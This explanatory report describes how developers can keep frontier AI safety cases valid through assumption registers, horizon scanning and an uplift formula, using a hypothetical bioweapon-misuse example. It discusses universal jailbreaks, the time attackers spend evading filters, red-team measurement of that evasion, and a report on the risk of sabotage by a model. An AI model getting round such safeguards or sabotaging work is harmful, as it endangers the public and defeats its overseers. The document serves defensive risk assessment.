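# Assumption registers and horizon scanning for AI safety cases

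## Safety cases and the outside facts they rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the first formal ones in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and industries including aviation, the railways and offshore drilling now use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that fixed design rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of a whole system. A safety case makes the company responsible for that assessment, and the system counts as unsafe until the company has argued convincingly that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents,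 although most practitioners consider them effective.

Around 2024, researchers began to adapt the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began sketching safety cases for models more advanced than those then available. It noted that two developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had already included something similar in their plans for highly capable models. AISI took its definition from a British defence standard, under which a safety case covers "a given application in a given environment". For an AI model, that environment includes the people who want to misuse it, the other models they could use instead, and the people who would try to stop them, all of which change outside the developer's control.

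### A small misuse case

A hypothetical developer offers a chat model over the internet. The model can help someone without laboratory training produce a known pathogen, so the developer has added a filter that checks every question and answer and blocks the dangerous ones.

The top-level claim in the developer's safety case is that the risk of a mass-casualty biological attack stays acceptably low while the model is on offer. The developer argues as follows. Few people try to make such a weapon. A novice who does try needs weeks of detailed help, and the filter stops nearly everyone who seeks that much help from the model. Free models are too weak to replace it. Anyone who still obtains good instructions has to buy DNA, and most suppliers check their orders for dangerous sequences. As evidence, the developer offers a test in which about one determined attacker in twenty got past the filter,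 along with interviews with biologists, police records of past plots, trials of the free models and a survey of DNA suppliers. The developer also assumes that what was true of the world at the time of writing will stay true for as long as the model is on offer, which none of this evidence can establish.

The filter result is a premise about the model and its safeguards. The developer can test the filter, repair it and test it again. The other steps are external premises, which are statements about the world outside the developer's control that must be true for the safety case to be sound.

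Premises about safeguards can also fail. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against biological weapons had not run on traffic through its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An inventory of the company's own systems could have caught that gap, but monitoring outside developments would not have.

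Some premises depend on both the developer's safeguards and the outside world. A universal jailbreak, for example, is a reusable method that gets a safeguarded model to answer most requests it should refuse. Outsiders discover such methods and may sell them, but the developer can also search for them, pay for reports of them and patch the model. It makes sense to treat resistance to jailbreaks as a premise about the safeguards, and the number and skill of the people looking for them as an external premise.

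### Four kinds of external premise

The external premises in the example fall into four kinds, and a safety case about hacking or fraud would have the same four.

| Kind | What the example needs to be true | A change that would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | About 20 people a year seriously try to make such a weapon | A violent movement takes up the idea and the number rises to 100 |
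| Alternatives available to them | No free model or manual gives a novice comparable help | Another company releases a free model that does |
| Defenders | Most DNA suppliers screen their orders | Buyers move to suppliers that do not screen |
| Steps an attack requires | A novice needs weeks of guidance and difficult bench work | A new kit removes the hardest laboratory steps |

Some kinds of outside facts are easier to monitor for changes than others. Any competent laboratory can download a free model and test it. Attackers are harder to track because they hide, and a developer sees mainly the ones who use its own product and get caught.

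Each kind of change can make the safety case wrong even if the model stays the same. In the first row, with 20 attempts a year and a filter that stops 19 out of 20 attackers, one attacker a year gets the model's help. Suppose the developer has judged that, given the other barriers, it could accept two. If the number of attempts rises to 100 a year, five attackers get help. The filter works as well as before, so repeating the original test would give the same result, but that result no longer supports the safety case's conclusion.

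A change in the steps of an attack weakens a safety case less visibly, because the same filter test result then implies a different level of protection. A filter that cuts most dangerous conversations short protects well against a project that needs weeks of advice, but poorly against one that needs a single good answer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on a similar premise about long guidance, and the company monitors for changes in the complexity of the attack and in the number of potential attackers.

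Outside changes can also make a safety case too pessimistic. If every DNA supplier began to screen, the hypothetical developer might be blocking legitimate biology questions for little gain in safety.

### Marginal and absolute risk

The claim in the example that the risk "stays acceptably low" could mean either marginal or absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what would exist without it, and absolute risk is the total with the system in use. The same event can raise one and lower the other.

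Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that an attempt has a 1% chance of success without the developer's model and a 3% chance with it on offer. The absolute risk per attempt is then 3%, and the marginal risk is two percentage points. Another company then releases an open-weight model that is about as helpful. Anyone can download its parameters, so its developer cannot enforce safeguards on the copies, and attackers whom the filter used to stop now turn to it. The chance of success rises to 4% without the first developer's model and 4.5% with it. Absolute risk has therefore risen by half, while marginal risk has fallen to half a percentage point, a quarter of its earlier level.

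The other kinds of premise affect risk differently. More attackers means more absolute and marginal risk over a year, and better DNA screening will usually lower both. An easier attack raises absolute risk but can raise or lower marginal risk. If a new kit removes the bench work that used to defeat novices, marginal risk rises because good instructions become more valuable. If the kit includes the instructions that the model used to supply, marginal risk falls.

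If a company argues only from marginal risk, its safety case becomes stronger when the world becomes more dangerous. Several companies that argue this way can each pass their own test by citing the others, while total risk rises. Using absolute risk also has a drawback. One company cannot control a total that depends on its competitors, so it might withdraw a useful model without making anyone safer.

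Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. The earlier version committed the company to bring its own models' absolute risk down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now points out that the overall level of risk depends on several developers. Its risk reports give both a marginal and an absolute assessment, which the blogger thezvi welcomed in *Anthropic Risk Report*. However, Anthropic uses "absolute" in a different sense, to mean the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like its own. It is safest to state which risk a claim concerns and to give the other beside it.

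### What the 2024 proposals asked for

The first proposals for frontier AI safety cases already allowed for change, though mostly change in the model. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wanted every safety case to state its scope by specifying the system, how people will get access to it, which later changes would require a new safety case, and any further limits. These limits included a period of validity, such as two years, and assumptions, such as a safeguard's resistance to jailbreaking.

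The worked sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows how an assumption can include the condition under which it expires. The imagined developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and for a stated amount of further training. Once the model's gains exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues also said that after release, developers should track key measurements and update the safety case at regular intervals, in response to triggers, or both. Their examples of triggers were a new jailbreak and a significant enhancement of the model after release. They warned in general terms that real-world information may invalidate a risk assessment, but their example assumptions did not include the number of attackers or the strength of competing models.

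*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies more on facts about the outside world. It sets out an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it could not do serious harm even without safeguards, and applies it to cyberattacks. For conventional attacks, the developer would identify the easiest harmful scenarios and test the model on them. In one scenario, the model helps a person without technical skills find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. To test this, the model attempts capture-the-flag exercises, in which a solver has to break into a system to find a hidden string of text. If it scores below a set threshold, the developer concludes that it cannot provide that help.

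Nobody can write such tests for kinds of attack that do not yet exist. For these the template relies on three pieces of evidence:

- E2.1, that the developer monitors the model, its uses and the wider threat landscape, probably with help from government bodies and specialist firms;
- E2.2, that a written protocol commits the developer to revise the safety case when the threat landscape changes;
- E2.3, that the developer can respond to a sudden risk, if necessary by taking the model offline.

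Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, object that this part of the template attaches evidence directly to a claim without the argument that should connect them. That argument matters because proof that a developer is monitoring for attacks does not explain why it would notice a new kind early enough to act. Goemans and colleagues listed this difficulty among the ways their own argument could fail. They noted that harm might occur faster than the developer can detect it and respond, and that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. They left the remedies to whoever writes a full safety case.

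The template's treatment of conventional attacks also relies on external premises, though less obviously. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well a person without technical skills performs using only internet search. That baseline depends on what is available online. Once people can download a capable model for free, the old baseline understates what they can do without the developer's product, and a threshold derived from it no longer reflects how much the product adds. Goemans and colleagues include explicit monitoring of the threat landscape under novel attacks, but conventional attacks need it too.

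Developers have since moved from proposals to published arguments about their own systems. Anthropic (2025) issued a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, together with a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic published its first full Risk Report in February 2026, and new editions are due every three to six months. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on observations that could change the company's assessment, but it deals with harmful actions by the model itself, not misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company assesses and reduces severe risks under Californian and European law.

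These documents are more open than anything that existed in 2024, but they still rely largely on self-reporting, as the Centre for the Governance of AI observes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. External premises partly avoid this problem. An outsider cannot inspect a company's filter logs, but can test an open-weight model or survey DNA suppliers without the company's permission.

### Five tasks

To keep a safety case in step with the world, a developer has to do five things.

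1. List the external premises in an assumption register, a maintained list that gives the evidence for each premise and names the person responsible for it.
2. Rank them by how much the conclusion depends on each, because nobody can watch all of them closely.
3. Watch an indicator for each important premise, that is, a quantity or event that shows whether the premise still holds. Alongside this goes horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change, including changes that no listed premise covers.
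4. Set a trigger in advance: the indicator value at which a reassessment must start. In the example the argument fails above 40 attempts a year, where a filter that stops nineteen attackers in twenty lets two through. That is its tipping point. The trigger has to come earlier, by at least the lead time, which is the time the developer needs to notice a change, decide on a response and put it in place.
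5. Review the premises on a schedule and after every trigger, and record a decision each time: keep the safety case, amend it, or restrict the model until a new one is ready.

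## Writing down the assumptions in a register

Many of a safety case's premises are unstated, so a developer has to find them before listing them. Experience in aviation suggests the search is worth the trouble. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. It traces the accidents to the requirements themselves, which engineers derive from a description of the aircraft, its surroundings and the hazards it may meet. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

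### Finding the premises

One way to find assumptions is to go through the argument step by step and ask what else must be true for each conclusion to follow. The hypothetical developer's conclusion depends on few people attempting an attack, which its safety case already states. It also depends on the filter's testers having been about as skilled and patient as real attackers, which the developer may never have thought to state.

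Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) at RAND, an American research organisation, start instead from what an organisation has chosen to do. Their *Assumption-Based Planning* defines an assumption as "an assertion about some characteristic of the future" that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. It advises planners to look for statements that reflect a real choice. An army that stresses attack over defence is probably counting on something about the world that makes attack the better option. A promise to produce high-quality soldiers reveals much less, because every army wants them. The same test works on AI companies. Anthropic gives priority to jailbreaks that work across many questions over those that work only briefly, because it expects attackers to need help for a long time.

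Unstated assumptions take more work to find. Dewar and colleagues read the documents behind a plan, interview its authors and listen to what people say in meetings. To show that a plan depends on an unstated assumption, they point out where the plan relies on it, how the plan would suffer if it were false, and that the documents contain nothing about what to do in that case. They tried this on a draft US Army doctrine from 1990 and agreed with its authors on a list of 23 assumptions, including eight that the authors had never stated. One was that American long-range weapons would remain effective. Dewar and colleagues published a sample of the list, in which they thought only the unstated assumptions were arguably important. This is a single case, and the researchers were judging their own finds, but it suggests that a developer should look beyond the premises its safety case already lists.

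### Notations for assumptions and doubts

Many safety engineers draw their arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Beside a claim, they can attach an assumption, which is a statement they accept without support, or context, which explains a term or points to a document. In a standard example, engineers argue that a control system is safe by dealing with each identified hazard in turn, and they attach the assumption that they have identified all the hazards.

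Safety cases sometimes present an assumption as context. In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, Graydon (2014) discusses a diagram that claims a very low failure rate and gives as context that the system "has no common mode failures", meaning that no single fault can disable several parts at once. If that statement is false, the claimed failure rate may be wrong too, so the statement should appear as an assumption. Graydon also found that the definitions of context allowed several readings, so one reader might take it as a claim to check and another as a pointer to background material. He was working from an earlier edition of the standard than ACWG's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021), but the distinction is still useful. In the misuse example, "a novice is someone without laboratory training" is context, while "a novice needs weeks of help" is an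 assumption and belongs in the register.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* includes guidance on large systems made up of smaller ones, each with its own safety case. An assumption in one of these safety cases can record how its system interacts with another. A premise about a competitor's open-weight model has a similar form, but the competitor may not keep a safety case that the developer can consult.

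Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and checking safety arguments, adds a way to record doubts as "defeaters", which are challenges to part of the argument. An exact defeater is the negation of a claim, for instance "a free model does give a novice comparable help", which the safety case's writers then try to support or refute. An exploratory defeater is a looser doubt, such as whether anyone has tried the newest free models. In a finished argument, every branch must end in evidence, an assumption or a residual risk, and the writers must have refuted every defeater or accepted it as a residual risk.

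The assumptions and residual risks can go straight into a register. Refuted defeaters are worth rechecking, because the refutation may depend on a fact that can change. For example, if the developer dismissed the doubt about free models by testing those available in March, a model released in April could revive it.

Bloomfield and Rushby want arguments so sound that no credible new information would change the judgement. A developer can hardly promise that for long about attackers or competing models. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, expect operating assumptions to fail during use. They propose updating the evidence for these assumptions on a regular cycle, and also when there are signs that the safety case needs revision.

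### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when planning for a single expected future no longer made sense. The method has five steps.

Planners first identify the important assumptions, those whose failure would force a significant change of plan. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "important". The Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies and had spent heavily on preparing to do so, but Dewar and colleagues did not count that assumption as important because the Army would operate in the same way without them. In his 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar prefers the term "load-bearing".

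The second step is to find the vulnerable assumptions. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the planning period, even if the event is unlikely. The length of the period matters because, given enough time, almost any assumption could fail. For a safety case, the obvious choice is the period over which the developer wants the case to remain valid.

In the remaining steps, planners define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. Signposts, which resemble triggers, are events or thresholds that clearly show a change in an assumption's vulnerability. Shaping actions influence whether the assumption fails, and hedging actions prepare the organisation in case it does. The hypothetical developer could shape the premise about DNA screening by helping small suppliers pay for screening. It could hedge by designing a stricter filter now, to be switched on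 if screening declines.

Dewar and colleagues illustrate the steps with the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high. Informal limits on Soviet gas in Western Europe helped keep them high, and Shell's planners saw that political reform in Moscow could end those limits. As a signpost, they watched for the rise of particular reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev. As a hedge, Shell cut the cost of the platform and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier.

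This success story was told afterwards, and there is little stronger evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove the value of a planning method, so they instead judge it by whether planners find it useful. Dewar's book describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 appeared to assume that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished.

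### A proposal to make developers declare their assumptions

A developer can keep a register for its own use, or a regulator can require one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that any regulation based on AI evaluations should require developers to publish the assumptions behind those evaluations and justify them. Third-party experts would assess the justifications. A developer would have to stop development, and in some cases deployment, if it provided no list or if its justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". Barnett and Thiergart would allow a developer to withhold details that might alert malicious actors to new kinds of attack.

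They list ten assumptions. Three concern existing models:

- Evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- Their test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, so that a model that fails the test cannot succeed at the real thing.
- They have drawn out the model's full abilities.

The other seven assumptions are forecasts about future models. One is that early warning abilities will appear well before dangerous ones, leaving evaluators enough time to notice.

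Most of these assumptions are about the quality of the tests, but some depend on the outside world. A test task is a good stand-in only if every route to the weapon requires the skill it measures. If a new laboratory kit opens a route that does not require that skill, a model could fail the test and still be dangerous.

The proposal would let regulators see the weakest parts of an argument, but it is far more demanding than a disclosure rule. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about existing models where the threat is human misuse. They see no current way to justify several of the others, particularly for AI systems that cause harm on their own. If applied strictly, the rule could therefore stop some development immediately. It would also give developers a reason to omit their weakest assumptions, so reviewers would need to search for missing assumptions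 as well as assess the listed ones.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) is less absolute, recommending independent assessment where the consequences are severe, the assumptions are disputed, or an institution's incentives make its own review hard to trust. Assessors would require more than a completed checklist, and would decide what evidence they need based on how severe and reversible the possible errors are and what alternatives exist.

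### What an entry contains

Suppose the developer's first draft of an entry is "Most DNA suppliers screen their orders." Almost nothing could prove this false, because "most" could mean 51% or 95%, and "screen" could mean checking every order or only unusual ones. The entry also has no date, and it is about the share of suppliers rather than orders, so it would remain true if many buyers moved to the few suppliers that do not screen.

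A better version is "Until the end of 2027, at least 80% of synthetic DNA orders will go to suppliers that check every order for dangerous sequences." A survey result of 70% would show that the premise has failed. The table gives the full entry, with illustrative figures.

| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | One claim about the world, with a quantity and a period | Until the end of 2027, at least 80% of orders go to suppliers that check every order |
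| Step supported | The part of the safety case that needs the claim | Anyone who obtains good instructions still has trouble buying DNA |
| Evidence | What supports the claim, and its date | Survey of suppliers, October 2026: 90% |
| Indicator | What the owner will watch | Yearly survey, plus test orders |
| Trigger | The value at which a reassessment must start | Blank until the developer has estimated its lead time |
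| Owner | One person, by role | Head of biosecurity policy |
| Review date | The latest date for the next check | 31 March 2027 |

The test orders are there because attackers can choose where to buy. Even if 90% of orders go to careful suppliers, an attacker looking for a careless one may find it, and a survey of ordinary purchases would not measure how easy that is.

### Anthropic's premises in register form

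Sections 4.6 and 4.7 of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report show how much of a register a reader can reconstruct from a published argument. They cover individuals or small groups who use AI to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic published a newer report in August 2026, but the February sections contain premises, evidence and a list of what the company monitors.

The central premise is that making a biological weapon takes months and that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over "weeks if not months". Anthropic admits that it has no confident view on whether a non-expert could get a detailed plan in one session and then work alone. It says it would have less confidence in its safeguards in that case, although its filters are also meant to block short requests and many jailbreaks seem to make the model's answers worse. Any developer could usefully note in its own entries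 what protection would remain if an assumption were wrong.

Another premise concerns highly effective universal jailbreaks that are easy to find with an internet search. Anthropic had predicted that these would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. In February 2026 it knew of none in more than six months. However, it had been slower than it hoped to fix jailbreaks that invited testers found privately, and it promised to return to the problem in its next report.

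The evidence for the absence of jailbreaks depends on how well Anthropic can search for them. Contractors search the open and hidden parts of the internet, but when they find nothing in private forums, the company says it is hard to know whether nothing is there or they cannot get in. In 2025 Anthropic also described after-the-fact monitoring of its own traffic as a possible way to measure how often people discover jailbreaks. It has since given this monitoring lower priority because it did not find it "actionable enough".

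| Premise | Evidence Anthropic gives | What it monitors | Published threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts need help for weeks or months | The complexity of the process | Significant changes in the access needed, the number of attackers or the complexity of the route | None |
| Effective public jailbreaks are available on one day in five to ten, or less | None known in over six months | Bug bounty reports and threat intelligence | An expected rate, but no level that forces a review |
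| Attackers are unlikely to find or buy a private jailbreak | Extensive testing finds only a limited number | Black-market sales and the number of active testers | None, though a market price above the bounty of up to $45,000 would be a warning |
| Attackers cannot use the unfiltered access given to trusted customers | Vetting of those customers | Reports of leaked credentials | None |
| The filters cover what attackers want to know | Broadly drawn rules on what to refuse | Expert advice and internal evaluations | None |
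| The filters work equally well on every platform | Identical test prompts | Regular batch tests | Pass or fail |

Anthropic also takes a periodic inventory of where its models are running and whether the safeguards still apply there. The description of the inventory omits how often it takes place and what it covers. The filter gap on the human-feedback platforms was still open when Anthropic published this list.

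None of the seven monitored items has a named owner or a numerical threshold. Anthropic removed some passages for public safety and may keep this information in internal documents, but without published thresholds and owners, an outsider cannot judge whether a new development should have led to a reassessment. The list also has no item on the strength of open-weight models or on defences outside the company, such as DNA screening. Both affect how much harm an attacker could do with or without Claude.

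### The example register, P1 to P5

The hypothetical developer includes those two subjects in its own register. The figures are illustrative. Each of the five statements applies until the end of 2027, and all are due for their first review on 31 March 2027.

| Premise | Statement | Evidence so far | Indicator | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: Number of attempts | No more than 40 people or groups a year seriously try to make a biological weapon | Police records suggest about 20 | New plots in police and court records; accounts banned for misuse | Head of threat intelligence |
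| P2: Need for sustained help | A novice needs at least three weeks of repeated guidance | Interviews with biologists | What novices achieve on harmless practice tasks after one day of unfiltered help | Head of biosecurity research |
| P3: No equally useful unsafeguarded model | No open-weight model scores within 10 points of the developer's own unfiltered model on a 100-point laboratory planning test | The best one is 25 points behind | Scores of newly released models | Head of evaluations |
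| P4: Jailbreaks short-lived | No effective universal jailbreak that is easy to find online works for more than seven days | The slowest repair so far took four days | Days from first public posting to repair | Head of safeguards |
| P5: Defenders keep their present level of protection | At least 80% of DNA orders go to suppliers that check every order | A survey found 90% | Yearly survey and test orders | Head of biosecurity policy |

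The limit in P1 is the tipping point from the misuse example. P4 depends on the developer's own repair work as well as on outsiders.

P4 counts consecutive days because P2 assumes that a novice needs sustained help. A jailbreak that works on one day in ten is available for about 36 days a year. A novice who needs three weeks of steady guidance will struggle to use those days if they are scattered, but will have more than enough time if they come in one stretch. An attacker might also resume work whenever a new jailbreak appears, so the owner of P4 should record the yearly total as well. If P2 is false and a single day of help is enough, the seven-day limit offers little protection.

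The statements simplify the world. For example, "a novice" covers people with very different skills. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, ask authors to identify such simplifications and show that they are "true enough" for the decision. For P2, the developer would need to show that even a talented novice takes about three weeks.

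### How registers go wrong

The most dangerous assumption may be one that nobody writes down. Dewar warns that an organisation can forget the assumptions behind a successful plan, or accept them so completely that nobody is allowed to question them. Other assumptions go unwritten because they are awkward to state. Dewar and colleagues noticed that the Army's planners had suppressed the assumption that a separate Army would still exist in 15 years. An AI company might be just as reluctant to write that its managers will withdraw a profitable model when the evidence shows they should. It helps to show the register to someone who did not write the safety case. Dewar suggests presenting the list as all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, since a newcomer will often add one that seems obvious. Sensitive entries can go into a restricted version, as long as someone reviews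 them.

A register can also grow too long to maintain. Dewar estimates that any significant plan rests on dozens or hundreds of assumptions, and important ones tend to accumulate from one planning cycle to the next. Reviewing 23 entries every quarter would take 92 checks a year, compared with 20 for the five entries in the example. Dewar and colleagues set no maximum, though they say 2,000 is clearly too many. They prefer to list assumptions generously at first and to cut the list only after considering which ones are vulnerable. In the Army study, they carried four of the 23 forward for detailed work. They also want senior leaders to take part in any cuts, because each deletion is a decision to stop preparing for a possible failure.

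Some entries fail because nobody can test them. Often the wording is at fault, as in the first draft on DNA screening, and adding a number, a date and a clear definition fixes it. Anthropic's conclusion that effective public jailbreaks "are rare" is harder to disprove than its prediction of one day in five to ten. Other premises are hard to measure however well the developer words them. P1 has a clear limit, but no one can count attackers who stay hidden. The developer should keep P1 in the register, note that the true number is unknown, and record the uncertainty as a residual risk that a named manager has accepted.

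## Working out which assumptions matter most

The hypothetical developer can rank the five premises in its register by working out how far each could move before the safety case's conclusion fails. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising spending plans, sets out a similar method. It defines a switching value as the value of a key variable at which an option stops being worth the money. It tells officials to calculate switching values for their preferred option and to stress-test assumptions that are uncertain or susceptible to change.

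An imaginary project in HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) shows why this helps with ranking. The project costs £2 million at the start and £958,000 to run, and its benefits are worth £3.54 million. It stops being worthwhile if the initial cost passes £2.582 million, which is 29% more than planned. A 40% rise in equipment costs removes only about a quarter of the project's net value, and those costs would have to rise by roughly 155% to remove all of it. The initial cost therefore deserves closer attention, unless equipment prices are far more volatile than building prices.

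A premise's switching value is the point at which the safety case's conclusion would change. To calculate it, a developer needs a formula that connects the premises to the risk.

### A formula for uplift

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces such a formula. It forms part of an example safety case that the institute wrote in 2025 with Redwood Research (an AI safety laboratory), the MATS research programme and MIT. The example concerns novices who use an AI assistant to make a dangerous pathogen. Its central idea is that safeguards slow attackers down, so a determined attacker who could eventually get every question answered may lose patience first.

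The formula uses these quantities:

- *a* is the expected number of attempts a year.
- *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- *T* is the time an attacker invests in an attempt. It varies between attackers, and f(t) describes how it is distributed.
- *p*(t) is the probability of success for an attacker who invests time t. It has three versions: p_none(t) with no assistant, p_pre(t) with an assistant that has no safeguards, and p_post(t) with the safeguards in place.
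- *E*(r) is the total time an attacker spends evading the safeguards to get r dangerous requests answered.

Risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success across all the attackers:

R(no assistant) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(with safeguards) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

U = R(with safeguards) − R(no assistant)

U is the uplift in expected harm, and therefore a measure of marginal risk. R(with safeguards) is the absolute risk.

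The published version of the first equation must have a misprint. It uses p_pre(t), the curve for an assistant without safeguards, where the surrounding definitions call for p_none(t). Taken literally, it would compare a safeguarded assistant with an unsafeguarded one. Safeguards only slow attackers down in this model, so the uplift could never be above zero and every assistant would pass. The calculation would also never use p_none(t), despite its careful definition.

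A further equation turns evasion time into protection. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. The chance of success is the same at the end of both:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a novice makes 10 requests a day and needs 300 answers, and that evading the safeguards for all 300 adds 60 days. After 90 days, this novice has the same chance of success as an unhindered one would have after 30, but a novice who gives up after two months won't reach that point.

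The developer measures E(r) by paying a red team to attack its safeguards. The team works through a set of dangerous requests while the developer records how long the team takes to get each answer and adds the time lost to account bans. Specialists in biological threats have to estimate a, D, T and p_none(t), which are mostly facts about the outside world.

### Where P1 to P5 enter the formula

| Premise | Quantity it affects | Effect if the premise fails |
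|---|---|---|
| P1: Number of attempts | a | Uplift and absolute risk rise in proportion |
| P2: Need for sustained help | The shape of p_pre(t) and the number of requests r | Success comes sooner, and evasion time protects less |
| P3: No equally useful unsafeguarded model | p_none(t) | Uplift falls, while absolute risk stays level or rises |
| P4: Jailbreaks short-lived | E(r) | Evasion time shrinks and p_post(t) moves towards p_pre(t) |
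| P5: Defenders keep their present level of protection | All three versions of p(t) | Uplift and absolute risk usually both rise |

Some defences would enter the formula elsewhere. DNA screening lowers the chance of success, but a stockpile of vaccines would lower D.

The formula also depends on simplifications that do not appear in the register. An attempt must last at least two weeks to count. Attempts are independent, and a fixed number occur each year, spread evenly. Attackers ask the same questions in the same order with or without safeguards. The assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. According to the paper, some of these assumptions are false, but a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk.

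The fixed number of attempts, *a*, is hard to reconcile with the AI Security Institute's own expectation that more people will try to evade safeguards after release. Many of them will be hobbyists or researchers with no interest in pathogens, so *a* may grow more slowly than the number of people. But their jailbreaks may reach people who are interested in pathogens.

### An illustrative calculation

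All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a quarter of the 20 people or groups a year in P1 keep going for the two weeks that the formula requires, so a = 5. D is 100 units of harm, and the average chance of success is 0.5% without the assistant and 0.7% with the safeguarded assistant. The developer has set a limit of U = 2.

Without the assistant, the expected harm is 5 × 100 × 0.005 = 2.5 units a year. With it, the expected harm is 5 × 100 × 0.007 = 3.5 units a year, which is the absolute risk. The uplift is the difference, 1.0, which is half the limit. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

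| Change | Attempts a year | Success without assistant | Success with assistant | Uplift | Absolute risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Attempts double (P1) | 10 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Attackers get more from the assistant (P2 or P4) | 5 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Other tools catch up (P3) | 5 | 0.65% | 0.7% | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Both chances of success double (P5) | 5 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.0 | 7.0 |

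Doubling the attempts takes uplift exactly to the limit. If a quarter of attackers still persist, ten lasting attempts correspond to 40 serious ones, which is the limit already in P1. The chance of success with the assistant can rise much less, by about 29%, before it reaches its tipping point at 0.9%. On this measure, the developer should worry most about P2 and P4, the premises that keep that chance low.

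P5 has about as much room as P1. It reaches its limit when the share of DNA orders going to suppliers without full checks doubles from 10% to 20%. If an attacker's chance of success rose in proportion to that share, uplift would reach its limit at exactly 20%. Proportionality is a crude assumption, because an attacker who already knows a careless supplier gains nothing when others become careless too.

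P3 differs from the rest because its failure lowers uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) measure harmful uplift against what conventional tools already enable, and those tools would then include the free model. Absolute risk stays at 3.5 in the table because the free model only duplicates help the assistant already gave.

How the premises rank depends on which risk the safety case limits. Suppose the developer also promised to keep absolute risk below 5. Absolute risk is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the damage, so a 43% rise in any one of them would breach the limit. The failure of P3, which could never breach the limit on uplift, would become a serious concern. If free models alone gave attackers a 1% chance of success, absolute risk would reach 5 even if the developer withdrew its product.

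Changing one quantity at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. Uplift is 1.5 if attempts rise by half, and also 1.5 if the chance of success with the assistant rises to 0.8%. If both happen, uplift is 2.25, which is above the limit. A developer should test combinations of changes that have a common cause, such as a widely known jailbreak that both weakens the filter and attracts new attackers.

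The formula uses the same a with and without the assistant, so it leaves out anyone who tries only because the assistant exists. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lets attempts, success and damage each differ between the two cases. If only four of the five attempts would have happened without the assistant, expected harm without it is 2.0 and uplift is 1.5, not 1.0. Counting this effect would halve the developer's margin, even though nothing in the world had changed.

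### How fast a failure takes effect

The ranking depends on how quickly an assumption could fail as well as its distance from the tipping point, because a slow failure leaves time to respond. The example safety case simulates a sudden failure. Novices begin attempts at random times, and the assistant has been available long enough for the yearly risk to level off. Then a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working completely.

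Averaged over many runs, risk rises after the jailbreak appears, crosses the limit three months later, and then levels off again at a higher value. It takes that long because attackers still have to do the work, even with unrestricted help. The hypothetical developer has promised to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, by improving the safeguards or restricting access, so it has about two months to spare.

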